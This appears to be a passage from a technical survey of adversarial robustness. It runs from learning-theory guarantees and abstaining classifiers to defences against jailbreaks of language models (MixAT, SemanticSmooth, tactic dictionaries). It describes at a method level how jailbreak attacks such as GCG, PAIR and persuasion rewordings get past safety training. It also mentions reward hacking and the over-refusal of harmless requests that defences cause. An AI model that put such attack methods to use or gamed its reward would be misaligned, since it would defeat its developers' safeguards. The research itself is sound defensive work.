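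Computers store numbers with limited precision, which makes every practical class finite. There are about a billion 32-bit numbers between 0 and 1, so an attacker could force about 30 mistakes on a threshold learner. For large networks, the same argument gives a limit too high to be useful. A network with 7 billion 16-bit weights has at most 2 to the power of 112 billion possible settings, which limits the best online learner to 112 billion mistakes. That learner would also be impossible to run in practice, because it would have to compare all those settings.

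A less precise attacker is also easier to handle. The attacker in the example wins by hitting an ever smaller gap. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) explains that if the adversary is "smoothed", so that it can't aim exactly, the VC dimension again determines the difficulty. If the attacker in the example could only choose a target range 0.01 wide, about 1% of its attempts would land in a gap 0.0001 wide. Whether real attackers are this imprecise is an empirical question, but gradient-based attacks on images are designed to be precise.

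### What an imperfect attacker can teach

Because PGD and other real attack programs can miss harmful changes, Montasser and colleagues also study a learner that can query only an imperfect attacker. The learner tries its current rule against one attack after another, updates the rule after each failure, and stops once a rule has survived

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{L}{\delta}$$

attacks in a row. With L = 10, ε = 5% and δ = 1%, this is about 138 attacks. A rule that fails 5% of the time would survive 138 attacks with a probability of about 0.08%. The learner tries at most 11 rules, so the chance of accepting one that bad is below 1%.

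The resulting guarantee covers only future attacks from the same program, and it assumes that some rule in the class withstands that program completely. The program may tailor its attack to each new rule after examining it, as PGD does, but its method must not change. A stronger attack program could succeed far more often against the same rule. After nine rounds of training, for example, KataGo was still vulnerable to a separately trained attacker unless it searched deeply.

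Ordinary adversarial training follows the same pattern and also needs only an attack program, not an explicit list of allowed perturbations. But Montasser and colleagues point out that adversarial training has no formal guarantee of protecting a network on new images, even against future attacks from the same program. Their own guarantee depends on an online learner that makes a limited number of mistakes, and training a deep network by gradient descent comes with no useful limit on mistakes.

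A system that keeps learning after release can get a broader guarantee. If it learns the correct label after every successful attack and updates its rule, attackers can succeed at most L times, even if they change their methods. This again assumes that some rule in the class withstands every attack. The lower bound for thresholds applies here too, so collecting more ordinary data in advance can't always reduce the number of successful attacks.

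### Choosing from a list of possible sets

Developers may not know which perturbation set applies but still be able to list the candidates. In *Robust Online Learning*, Ashkezari (2026) studies a game in which the learner sees an altered input, predicts its label, and then learns the original input and the correct label. If the learner knows the perturbation set, the smallest limit it can guarantee on its number of mistakes equals a new version of the Littlestone dimension adapted to altered inputs.

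If the learner knows only that the true perturbation set belongs to a finite family, Ashkezari's limits on its mistakes grow with the logarithm of the family's size. There are more than 500,000 combinations of 19 kinds of change, but the logarithm of that number is only about 4.5 times the logarithm of 19. The number of mistakes can therefore stay manageable even with very many combinations, although the learner may still have to do a lot of computation for each candidate. The result doesn't cover an attack that nobody has thought of, because the true set has to be in the family.

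### Arbitrary inputs and the option not to answer

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, drop the perturbation set. Their examples include spammers who get explicit images past a filter by making conspicuous changes, such as adding a large coloured rectangle. The learner first trains a rule h on labelled examples from an ordinary distribution P. An adversary who knows everything, including h, then replaces any number of test inputs with whatever it likes. The learner sees the test inputs without labels and decides which ones to answer.

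The learner must be able to abstain, as an example with intervals on a line shows. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" inside some unknown interval and "no" outside it. The training examples between 3 and 5 are all "yes", and the nearest "no" examples are at 1 and 7. The interval could start anywhere between 1 and 3 and end anywhere between 5 and 7. A learner that has to answer must guess at 6, and if it guesses wrong, an adversary can raise its error rate to 100% by setting every test input to 6. A learner that abstains in those two ranges makes no mistakes.

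Abstaining isn't enough if the training data contains no "yes" examples. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, all "no". The "yes" interval might be empty, or it might lie in any of the 1,001 gaps between and around them. If the learner abstains in every gap, it abstains on almost all new inputs, including ordinary ones. If it answers "no" everywhere, the adversary can put all the test inputs inside the interval, where "no" is wrong.

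Seeing the test inputs solves this problem. Given 1,000 test inputs, the learner can abstain in any gap that holds more than 30 of them and answer "no" elsewhere. The hidden interval lies within a single gap, so the learner makes at most 30 mistakes. When the test inputs are ordinary, each gap holds about one on average, and the chance that any gap holds more than 30 is below one in a million, so the learner almost never abstains on ordinary data. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) notes that such guarantees provably require unlabelled test inputs.

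Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, extends this idea to any class with a finite VC dimension.

1. Train a rule h on the labelled examples.
2. Look for another rule in the class that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the test inputs still accepted.
3. If there is one, reject every input on which the two rules disagree, and return to step 2.
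4. If there is none, answer the remaining inputs with h.

The correct rule agrees with h on all the training examples, since h makes no mistakes there. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the test inputs still accepted, the correct rule would qualify in step 2 and the algorithm would continue. It therefore stops only when the error on the test inputs is at most ε. Each round rejects more than a share ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. The algorithm also never rejects a training example, so it seldom rejects new inputs from the same distribution.

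With n training examples and n test inputs, both the error on the altered test set and the share of the original test inputs that the learner would reject are, with probability 1 − δ, at most

$$\varepsilon^{*}=\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n}+\frac1n\log_2\frac1\delta$$

Intervals have a VC dimension, d, of 2, so with n = 10,000 and δ = 1%, the limit is about 7.6%. For some classes, no method can improve on the square root of d/n by more than constant and logarithmic factors. Halving the limit therefore takes about four times as much data, compared with twice as much in ordinary learning. A large network with a VC dimension of one billion would need more than 70 billion labelled examples, and as many test inputs, to bring the limit below 100%.

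### What abstaining costs

Rejectron limits how often the learner rejects ordinary inputs, but not how often it rejects altered ones. The share of test inputs it rejects can be as high as ε* plus the share the adversary altered. If the adversary alters 30% of the inputs, the interval learner might reject up to 37.6%. If the adversary alters all of them, it might reject everything. Rejecting altered inputs may be acceptable for a spam filter, but a self-driving car still has to respond to an altered road sign.

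A guarantee that allowed unlimited abstention would be meaningless, because a learner could meet it by refusing to answer anything. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) limits rejections on ordinary data for this reason. A chatbot trained this way could still refuse many harmless requests in an unfamiliar language, because these would look unlike its training data.

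The learner also needs a batch of inputs before it can select which to answer. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a company could classify images immediately and run the check once a day, so that staff can review the rejected images.

In their experiment, they trained classifiers on eight handwritten lower-case letters, found one misclassified example of each letter, and added 3,000 nearly identical copies of each example to the test set. SelectiveNet, an earlier method that can abstain but doesn't use the test inputs, had an error rate of 0.02% on ordinary letters and 76.8% on the attacked set. The second figure presumably refers to the added copies alone, since they made up only half of that set. A simple variant of Rejectron, which trains a second classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs, kept both errors and rejections of ordinary letters low. However, thousands of near-copies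 are easy to spot as a group, so the experiment doesn't show how well the variant would handle a more varied attack.

The guarantee assumes that some rule in the class is perfect in both training and testing. If the best rule is wrong 2% of the time, no learner can guarantee that both errors and rejections stay below 5%. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a new error limit for imperfect rules:

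$$\text{error on accepted test inputs}\;\le\;\lambda_{\text{test}}+R\,(\lambda_{\text{train}}+\text{training error})+\varepsilon$$

Here the λs are the errors of a reference rule on the test and training distributions, and R is a number greater than 1. If the training error and both λs are 1% and R is 5, the limit is 11% plus ε. The proof requires polynomials that closely bound the reference rule from above and below, which is a strong condition. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends Rejectron to systems that learn a series of actions by imitation and may stop when their environment changes.

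A learner that sees the test inputs doesn't always need to abstain. *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) shows that if the learner also knows the perturbation set, it can answer every input by choosing a rule that is robust around both the training examples and the altered test inputs. For intervals with n = 10,000, this would limit the error to less than 0.4%. For a norm ball of radius γ, however, the proof assumes that some rule in the class makes no errors within radius 2γ.

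### Bounding the harm from a broader attack

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, consider a developer who trains against one perturbation set, S, and then faces a larger set, T, that contains it. They don't assume access to the attacker or the test inputs. They divide the model into a feature extractor h, which turns an input into a list of numbers, and a final classifier that uses those numbers. The variation of h over T is the greatest distance between the features of any two altered versions of an input, averaged over the data:

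$$V(h,T)=\mathbb{E}\max_{x_1,x_2\in T(x)}\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|_2$$

The expected worst-case losses L_T and L_S under the two attacks then satisfy

$$L_T-L_S\;\le\;\rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T)$$

where σ limits how fast the classifier's output can change as the features change, and ρ limits how fast the loss can change with the output. The reason is simple. The worst input in S and the worst input in T both belong to T, so the distance between their features is at most the largest distance within T.

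The two-input classifier with weights (1, −0.5) shows how loose the theorem's limit can be. If its score is the only feature and the loss is 1 minus the score, ρ and σ are both 1. For the input (0.5, 0.1), changes within the ℓ∞ limit of 0.2 produce scores from 0.15 to 0.75, and flipping the two numbers gives −0.15. If T adds the flip to S, the variation over T is 0.75 + 0.15 = 0.9. The worst loss rises by only 0.3, from 0.85 to 1.15, while the theorem allows a rise of 0.9.

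A developer who doesn't know T can't measure the variation over it. Dai and colleagues therefore assume that an "expansion function" exists, which limits the variation over T in terms of the variation over S for every feature extractor in the class. Under that assumption, reducing the variation over S also lowers the limit on the harm from T. This suggests adding a penalty to adversarial training:

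$$\min_{f}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x_i)}\ell(f(x'),y_i)+\lambda\max_{x',x''\in S(x_i)}\|h(x')-h(x'')\|_2\Big]$$

The first term is the usual worst-case loss. For the second, PGD alters two copies of the image at once to push their features as far apart as possible. This is the variation regularisation that raised the UA2 score of perceptual adversarial training in Kaufmann and colleagues' tests.

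Dai and colleagues also combined the penalty with ordinary norm-bounded training. The table shows the percentage accuracy of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. The last two columns include the attack used in training. The last column adds stronger ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, warping and recolouring, and counts an image as correct only if the network withstands all the attacks.

| Training attack | Penalty weight λ | No attack | Training attack | Warping | All attacks |
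|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 0 | 88.5 | 66.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 1 | 85.2 | 67.4 | 34.4 | 11.8 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 0 | 82.8 | 47.5 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 0.5 | 72.9 | 48.8 | 18.6 | 12.6 |

The penalty helps a great deal against warping, which neither network trained on, but even the better network fails on more than 87% of images when the attacker can choose among all the attacks. With ℓ∞ training, the penalty also lowers accuracy on unaltered images by ten points.

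The theory explains this improvement only if an expansion function exists. Dai and colleagues prove that one exists for linear feature extractors and norm balls, provided the extractor doesn't stretch some directions far more than others. They also show that none exists in general if S contains only the original input, because the variation over S is then zero whatever the features do elsewhere. A sufficiently flexible network could cause the same problem with a larger S by keeping its features constant inside every training ball and changing them sharply outside.

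Real networks may not behave this way. Dai and colleagues measured the variation of 315 saved versions of ResNet-18 for each of two training norms. In all four pairs of attacks, the variation under the broader attack stayed below a modest multiple of the variation under the training attack. But the broader attacks were also ℓ∞ and ℓ2 changes, against which robustness already carries over fairly well. The measurements don't cover snow, colour changes or reworded text, where the link is likely to be weaker.

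## Which changes to training help against attacks left out of it?

The proofs about unknown attacks give no useful guarantee for a large network, so developers have to test a defence on attacks they left out of its training. To improve the results, some researchers still limit the attacker's changes but apply the limit to something closer to meaning than pixels or token embeddings, such as how old a face looks. Others train on a wider range of attacks.

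Training on a wider mix of perturbations has worked better so far, at least for language models. Training Qwen2.5-14B on both paraphrases and embedding noise cut the share of harmful requests that got through in at least one of seven tests from 100% to 15%, even though five of the tests used attacks left out of training. But the model then answered only 40% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, down from 99%. The left-out attacks that these methods stop also tend to resemble something in the training data.

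### Limiting changes of style in faces

A face-recognition model turns a photograph into a list of numbers, and the system reports a match if that list is similar enough to the one for a stored photograph. An attacker can avoid a match by editing the photograph so that the person looks a little older or faces another way. In *STYLEAT*, Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained face-recognition models to withstand such edits.

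Their attack, BoundStyle, uses StyleGAN3, a model that generates a face from a list of numbers called a latent code. Changing the code slightly alters features such as age, lighting or pose. BoundStyle looks for the change δ that makes the edited face least similar to the stored photograph x_e, while keeping its ℓ2 length within a limit β:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\beta}\ \mathrm{sim}\big(F(G(l+\delta)),\,F(x_e)\big)$$

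Here l is the latent code of the original face, G is the generator and F is the recognition model. Perceptual adversarial training also replaced pixel distance with distance in a network's features, but StyleAT searches directly among the faces a generator can produce.

1. Find the latent code that reproduces each training photograph. This only has to be done once.
2. Edit each face with three steps of BoundStyle, with β = 3.
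3. Add pixel noise to the edited face, using two steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) and an ℓ∞ limit of 24/255.
4. Train the recognition model to place the original, edited and noisy faces closer to another photograph of the same person than to the most similar photograph of someone else.

Shapira and colleagues then tested the models against DiffPrivate, an attack they had left out of training, which edits faces with a diffusion model. It takes about 79 seconds per picture, nearly ten times as long as BoundStyle, so training on it would be slow. The table shows the percentage of 216 same-person photograph pairs that a ResNet model still matched. The numbers after each attack are its limits, which aren't comparable between the two attacks. "Patches" is an older defence that trains on small adversarial patches stuck onto the picture.

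| Training | BoundStyle, 2 | BoundStyle, 3 | DiffPrivate, 4 | DiffPrivate, 5 | DiffPrivate, 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.8 | 39.5 | 71.8 | 41.7 | 33.8 |
| Patches | 69.4 | 35.4 | 85.6 | 54.6 | 42.6 |
| StyleAT without pixel noise | 83.8 | 51.9 | 79.6 | 46.3 | 38.0 |
| StyleAT | 84.3 | 50.7 | 86.6 | 54.2 | 47.2 |

StyleAT improved accuracy against DiffPrivate, the held-out attack, by 12 to 15 points, but much of the gain came from training on pixel noise. At DiffPrivate's highest limit, training on style changes alone added about 4 points, and the noise added another 9. Shapira and colleagues found that DiffPrivate leaves faint noise in a picture as well as visible edits, and that JPEG compression, which removes fine detail, weakens the attack. So although the attack was new to the model, it included a kind of change the model had trained on. Training on patches, without any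 style changes, did about as well as StyleAT at two of the three limits.

The gains were also smaller on a second dataset of 156 pairs, where accuracy at DiffPrivate's highest limit rose only from 17.4% to 18.1%. StyleAT's accuracy on unaltered photographs stayed above 99% on both datasets.

A limit on the latent code doesn't guarantee that a face remains recognisable. Shapira and colleagues asked 181 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The participants were right about 85% of the time for unaltered photographs of the same person, 64.8% of the time after BoundStyle edits with β = 1, and 33.2% with β = 3, the limit used in training. At that limit, the undefended ResNet did about as well as the participants. Some of the edited faces may no longer look like the same person, in which case a model arguably shouldn't match them.

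In face recognition, the counterpart of over-refusal is matching the wrong person. Shapira and colleagues set each model's threshold so that about 1% of unaltered pairs of different people would match. But they tested only attackers trying to avoid recognition, so we don't know whether tolerating large changes in appearance makes impersonation easier. The method also takes a lot of computation. Preparing the latent codes and the generator took about nine GPU-days, and training each recognition model took about four days on eight GPUs.

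### Limiting changes of meaning in text

For text, Fu and Barez used the language model's own loss as a stand-in for meaning when they reversed latent adversarial training (LAT). Their method, latent adversarial paraphrasing, solves this problem:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad |J_\delta-J_0|\le\epsilon$$

Here J₀ is the loss on a good answer to the original question, and J_δ is the loss after adding δ to the hidden states at one layer. PGD can't enforce this limit because there's no simple way to find the nearest δ that satisfies it, so the training uses a penalty with an adjustable weight λ.

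1. Adjust δ to make it longer, while penalising any change in the loss beyond ϵ, multiplied by λ.
2. Increase λ if the loss has risen by more than ϵ, and otherwise reduce it.
3. Repeat both steps several times.
4. Keep δ fixed and train the model to give the good answer despite it, alongside ordinary fine-tuning.

This limit excludes the paraphrases that matter most for training. A paraphrase that makes the model answer badly sharply raises the loss on the good answer, which puts it outside the limit. With ϵ = 0.1, the largest value Fu and Barez analysed, a paraphrase at the limit makes each token of the good answer only about 10% less likely on average, assuming that the loss is averaged over tokens. The model already copes with such changes, so training on them corrects little. The problem would be worse for a jailbreak defence, because a successful jailbreak is a paraphrase that makes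 a refusal much less likely.

The changes may also have been too small to resemble real paraphrases. In Llama-3-8B, δ reached a length of at most about 0.35, whereas the hidden states of paraphrases in Llama-2-13B were typically 10 to 35 apart. The two models' hidden states may differ in scale, but probably not enough to explain that gap.

The results fit this explanation. Fu and Barez trained without any paraphrases. Their method raised Mistral-7B's win rate against GPT-4's answers, averaged over all the test paraphrases, from 12.6% with ordinary fine-tuning to 14.1%. On each question's worst paraphrase, the win rate rose from 0.01% to 1.59%, but adding 10,000 paraphrases to the training data gave 1.64%.

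In a second experiment in the same paper, the worst-case win rate for Llama-3-8B was 4.98% instead of 1.99%, a larger difference than most of the gaps between methods. The training didn't noticeably reduce scores on knowledge tests.

### Paraphrases with noise around them

*MixAT* keeps the norm ball of continuous adversarial training (CAT) but often centres it on a paraphrase of the request instead of the original.

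1. Take a batch of harmful requests.
2. With a probability of 50%, replace the requests with versions that another language model has rewritten using one of 40 persuasion strategies.
3. Search for the most harmful embedding noise around each request or paraphrase, as in CAT.
4. Train the model to refuse despite the noise, and to keep answering ordinary questions.

If R(x) is the set of paraphrases of a request x, the perturbation set is

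$$\{\,x'+\delta:\ x'\in R(x),\ \|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon\,\}$$

so the model trains on both kinds of change at once. A simpler variant, DualAT, trains on paraphrases without noise in some batches and on noisy original requests in others.

The next table shows how often each attack succeeded on Qwen2.5-14B, as a percentage of 40 harmful requests. TAP, like PAIR, uses a language model to keep rewriting a request, and AutoDAN automatically refines readable jailbreak prompts. "Any" also counts direct requests. The last column shows the share of XSTest's harmless requests that the model answered.

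| Training | Persuasion | TAP | PAIR | AutoDAN | GCG | Human-written | Any | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 75.0 | 82.5 | 37.5 | 70.0 | 100 | 100 | 99.2 |
| CAT | 30.0 | 62.5 | 72.5 | 0 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 92.5 | 52.4 |
| Paraphrases only | 10.0 | 27.5 | 50.0 | 0 | 67.5 | 2.5 | 85.0 | 71.6 |
| MixAT | 0 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 0 | 5.0 | 0 | 15.0 | 40.4 |
| MixAT with GCG | 0 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 5.0 | 46.8 |

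Training on embedding noise alone stopped most GCG attacks but few PAIR attacks, and training on paraphrases alone barely affected GCG. Combining them stopped both attacks and reduced PAIR's success rate far more than either did alone. Adding the noise to the paraphrases, as MixAT does, also seems to help. On Llama-3-8B, at least one attack succeeded on 25% of requests after MixAT and 37.5% after DualAT, which uses the two separately, though the difference is only five requests.

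The held-out attacks use different algorithms from the training attacks, but they mostly make similar kinds of change. TAP and PAIR rewrite requests in fluent language, as the persuasion strategies used in training do, and earlier experiments had shown that embedding noise protects against GCG. When Hu and colleagues attacked MixAT models with prompts from a diffusion model, the attacks still succeeded on about three quarters of requests.

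MixAT causes much more over-refusal in some models than in others. After MixAT training, the share of XSTest requests answered fell from 98% to 40% on Llama-3-8B, but only from 98.8% to 74% on Zephyr-7B, where CAT lowered it to 50%. Developers can reduce over-refusal by scaling down the changes that training made to the weights. On Zephyr-7B, keeping between half and all of the change gave good robustness with little loss of usefulness.

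MixAT took four hours to train Zephyr-7B on two GPUs, compared with 6 hours 40 minutes for CAT, mainly because it used 300 training steps instead of 760. Adding GCG examples made training on a single GPU nearly eight times as long, at 16 hours. It also helps to generate the attacks against the model as it changes during training. When the researchers generated them all against the original Llama-3-8B instead, the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded rose from 25% to 52.5%.

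### Training across attacks on text-scoring models

Chatbot experiments usually rely on another model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, avoided this by studying models that score texts. Some rank passages for a search engine, while others, called reward models, rate a chatbot's answers during its training. An attack succeeds if, for instance, an irrelevant passage ranks first or a worse answer outscores a better one.

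The researchers trained models against one kind of attack at a time and tested each model against every kind.

1. Make one small change to a text. This could be a misspelling or other crude edit, a token swap chosen with gradients (as in GCG), or an inserted sentence that has nothing to do with the text.
2. Score the original text x and the altered text x′.
3. Add a penalty to the usual loss if the altered text scores higher:

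$$w\,\max\big(0,\ s(x')-s(x)\big)^2$$

Here s is the score and w sets the strength of the training. The embedding noise comes from a single step of PGD. Another method trains models to give paraphrases similar scores. A combined method adds noise to every example and applies one randomly chosen kind of text change to it.

The table shows attack success rates against reward models with 3 billion parameters. The brackets give the average number of edits an attack needed, with failures counted as 512. "Plausible swaps" replaces words with others that are likely in context according to a language model, and none of the methods trained on this attack.

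| Training | Crude edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% |
| Crude edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% |
| Embedding noise | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) | 1.99% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% |
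| Paraphrases | 92.7% (128) | 94.0% (118) | 98.7% (61) | 2.23% |
| Combined | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% |

Combined training helped considerably against the attacks it included, but the success rate of plausible swaps fell only from 99.3% to 97.0%. Those attacks did need about 70% more edits. Tamber and colleagues gave attackers a large budget of up to 256 candidate texts at each of 512 steps, and showed that a smaller budget makes a defence look much stronger than it is.

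Robustness carried over poorly between edits and inserted sentences. In models that rerank search results, embedding noise reduced the success rate of inserted sentences only from 21.1% to 20.1%, and training on crude edits raised it to 23.0%. Training on inserted sentences cut that rate to 0.2%, but the success rate of gradient-guided swaps rose from 97.9% to 100%. Reward models were a partial exception, since training on inserted sentences also made them more robust to edits.

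Paraphrases helped much less here than in *MixAT*, probably in part because these were ordinary rewordings, while those in *MixAT* were written to persuade a model to comply.

Combined training had little effect on ordinary performance. Average accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.9% for the reward models, while the rerankers' average score rose from 61.5 to 62.4. These models can't over-refuse, because they give scores instead of answers. Training took about 36 GPU-hours for a reward model and 160 for a reranker.

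Tamber and colleagues also tested the reward models against reward hacking, the tendency of a chatbot in training to find answers that score well without being good. They trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B with an ordinary reward model and another with a reward model that had undergone combined training, then used a separate model to compare the two chatbots' answers. The chatbot trained with the more robust reward model was rated better 46.1% of the time and the other 39.9% of the time, with the rest tied. The gain is small, and answer quality is only indirect evidence of less reward hacking. Still, the chatbot could exploit any weakness it found, which makes this a broader test than a fixed attack.

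### Simulating jailbreaks inside the model

*Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) describes a defence that trains without jailbreak prompts by simulating the effect a jailbreak might have on a model's hidden states. Yu and colleagues did something similar by removing a single refusal feature, but the newer method searches for many directions.

The search builds on *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, a 2024 project that looked for changes to an early layer that would alter later layers as much as possible. Even with one prompt, it found changes that brought out a range of behaviours, and some overrode the model's safety training. The defence repeats two steps.

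1. Start from the hidden states of harmful requests that the model refuses. Search for varied directions that strongly affect later layers and that the current defence handles badly, then move a fixed distance along them.
2. Train a small separate network to push the resulting states back towards refusal, while leaving the hidden states of harmless requests almost unchanged.

The language model's weights stay the same, and the small network adjusts the model's hidden states whenever it runs. The researchers tested three models against six well-known families of jailbreaks, all left out of training, and most attack success rates were below 5%.

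According to a third-party summary of *Steering Beyond the Support*, the paper's method lowered the average harmfulness score on Mistral-7B from 59.7 to 5.3 out of 100. LAT reached 6.7 and circuit breakers 5.4, so the new method was only slightly more robust. Its main advantage was that it refused fewer harmless requests, 16% to 23% compared with about 30% to 80% for the other two. According to the summary, the method may miss jailbreaks written in code or cipher, because moving in a straight line from a refused request may never reach the hidden states those jailbreaks produce.

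### Training on combinations of old tactics

Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Adversarial Déjà Vu* that most new jailbreaks recombine tactics from earlier ones. If so, developers could prepare for future attacks by training on combinations of known tactics. The paper's project page outlines the method.

1. Collect jailbreak prompts from 32 papers published between November 2022 and November 2024, together with the plain requests behind them.
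2. Compare each jailbreak with its plain request and have a language model describe the tactics used. This produced 16,901 descriptions.
3. Compress the descriptions into a dictionary of about 397 basic tactics.
4. Rewrite harmful requests using several tactics at once, such as asking for computer code while appealing to authority.
5. Train the model to resist the rewritten requests.

Dabas and colleagues report that this substantially improved robustness to unseen attacks, including ones spread over several messages, with little over-refusal. Their open model resisted most families of attack better than o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, at a similar rate of over-refusal. Covering more tactics helped more than just adding examples, consistent with Hu and colleagues' finding that more varied prompts improve robustness. Combining more tactics in each training prompt also helped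 against more complex attacks.

*Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* also shows that published tactics remain useful to attackers. It describes an attacking model that starts with ideas taken from jailbreak papers and then trains against a defending model. In the first round, its attacks succeeded 73% of the time against a model protected by circuit breakers, and the same attacks succeeded 57% of the time against a model trained with LAT.

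### Do new jailbreaks recombine old tactics?

To test their hypothesis, Dabas and colleagues built the dictionary from attacks published before 15 August 2024 and used it to reconstruct the tactics in later ones. The usual way to do this is to represent each description as a vector z and look for a mixture of dictionary vectors d_k that comes close to it:

$$\min_{a}\ \Big\|z-\sum_k a_k d_k\Big\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_k|a_k|$$

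The second term pushes most of the weights a_k to zero, so each explanation uses only a few tactics. On average, it took five to seven old tactics to explain a new one. A score for how well the old tactics explained the new ones rose as the dictionary covered more attacks, then levelled off at about 4.3 to 4.4, apparently out of 5. Dabas and colleagues take this as a sign that new attacks contain fewer and fewer new ideas.

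A dictionary of old tactics can miss part of a new one even when the reconstruction looks good. Suppose the dictionary contains only (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and a new tactic is (0.6, 0.6, 0.5). Ignoring the penalty on the weights, the best reconstruction is (0.6, 0.6, 0), which has a cosine similarity of 0.86 to the new tactic but leaves out the third number. If that part is what makes the attack work, no combination of the old tactics will prepare a model for it. A score that levels off below the maximum could mean that the old tactics never capture some part of the new attacks.

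The dictionary is also so flexible that a fairly good match may exist for almost anything. There are about 5 trillion ways to choose six tactics from 397, even before assigning weights. A useful control would be to reconstruct techniques from an unrelated field, such as advertising. If those techniques scored nearly as well, the result for jailbreaks would mean little.

A model may fail to resist a new attack even if the attack can be described perfectly in terms of old tactics. KataGo, for example, kept losing to new variations on the ring attack. The success of Dabas and colleagues' training against later attacks is therefore better evidence for their approach than the reconstruction score is.

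However, those attacks were chosen by date, not because they worked differently. The collection ends in November 2024, so the newest attacks appeared only three or four months after the cutoff. Researchers often build on recent work, so new attacks can resemble earlier ones. Dabas and colleagues point to two attacks that both disguise requests as academic research. The date split is a fair test of whether a defence will hold up against attacks that appear in the next few months. It is a weaker test of whether a defence will hold up against attackers who know that the model has trained on all the familiar tactics. Attackers have little reason to invent new tactics while old ones still work, so past attacks may understate how inventive they could be.

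A harder test would remove an entire kind of tactic from the dictionary, whatever its date, and then attack the trained model with it. Results from other defences suggest that training could protect much less well against a tactic left out this way. Tamber and colleagues' combined training barely reduced the success of plausible word swaps. The summary of *Steering Beyond the Support* describes a similar failure in an earlier defence that also adjusts hidden states. With that defence trained on some families of jailbreaks, Mistral-7B scored 1.8 to 8.4 for harmfulness on those families but above 30 on the ones left out.

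## Can a defence avoid depending on the kind of attack?

Training on more kinds of attack helps most against attacks that resemble the training examples. Developers can instead add a defence that runs when someone uses the model, such as a program that rewords a prompt before the model answers it or checks the answer before the user receives it. These defences don't need a perturbation set, and some need no examples of attacks.

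Perturbation-agnostic methods still rely on assumptions about the attack. Rewording the input helps only if it breaks the attack, and checking the answer helps only if the answer looks harmful. An attacker who knows the defence can look for attacks that violate its assumption. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tailored attacks to 12 published defences for language models and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

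### Averaging over reworded prompts

Many jailbreaks depend on exact wording. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents SemanticSmooth, a method in which the model answers several reworded copies of a prompt.

1. A small selection network chooses a change for each of ten copies. It can correct the spelling, put verbs in the past tense, use synonyms, translate into French, summarise, paraphrase or reformat.
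2. The language model rewrites the copies and answers each one.
3. A judge model decides which answers are refusals.
4. The system takes a majority vote and returns a random answer from the winning side.

If each copy independently gets a harmful answer with probability p, and a tie counts as a refusal, the attack succeeds with probability

$$\sum_{k=6}^{10}\binom{10}{k}p^k(1-p)^{10-k}$$

This is about 5% when p is 30%, but 85% when p is 70%. Voting therefore weakens attacks with a low p but strengthens those with a high p.

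The table shows results for Vicuna-13B, mostly as percentages. "Transferred" attacks use prompts written against the undefended model, while "direct" attacks run against the defended one. PromptRS refines a jailbreak by random search. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of an older model, and PiQA tests everyday physical knowledge. The last column gives the average time per prompt on one GPU.

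| Defence | GCG, transferred | PAIR, transferred | PromptRS, transferred | PAIR, direct | PromptRS, direct | AlpacaEval | PiQA | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3 | 93.7 | 94.7 | 74.7 | 94.0 | 86.9 | 68.4 | 0.7 |
| Random character swaps | 2.7 | 50.0 | 57.3 | 48.7 | 37.3 | 58.7 | 25.6 | 7.8 |
| Summaries only | 5.3 | 26.7 | 32.0 | 41.3 | 26.7 | 63.1 | 58.4 | 43.8 |
| SemanticSmooth | 4.0 | 22.0 | 28.7 | 36.0 | 22.7 | 84.4 | 67.4 | 51.4 |
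| LLMFilter | 5.3 | 32.7 | 36.7 | 44.7 | 50.7 | 68.4 | 62.8 | 1.2 |
| Erase-and-check | 1.3 | 15.3 | 4.7 | 28.7 | 18.7 | 62.8 | 28.6 | 4.4 |

SemanticSmooth stops nearly all GCG strings and only slightly reduces the model's usefulness. It's weaker against PAIR's fluent prompts, cutting their success rate by about three quarters when they are transferred but only by half when PAIR attacks the defended model directly.

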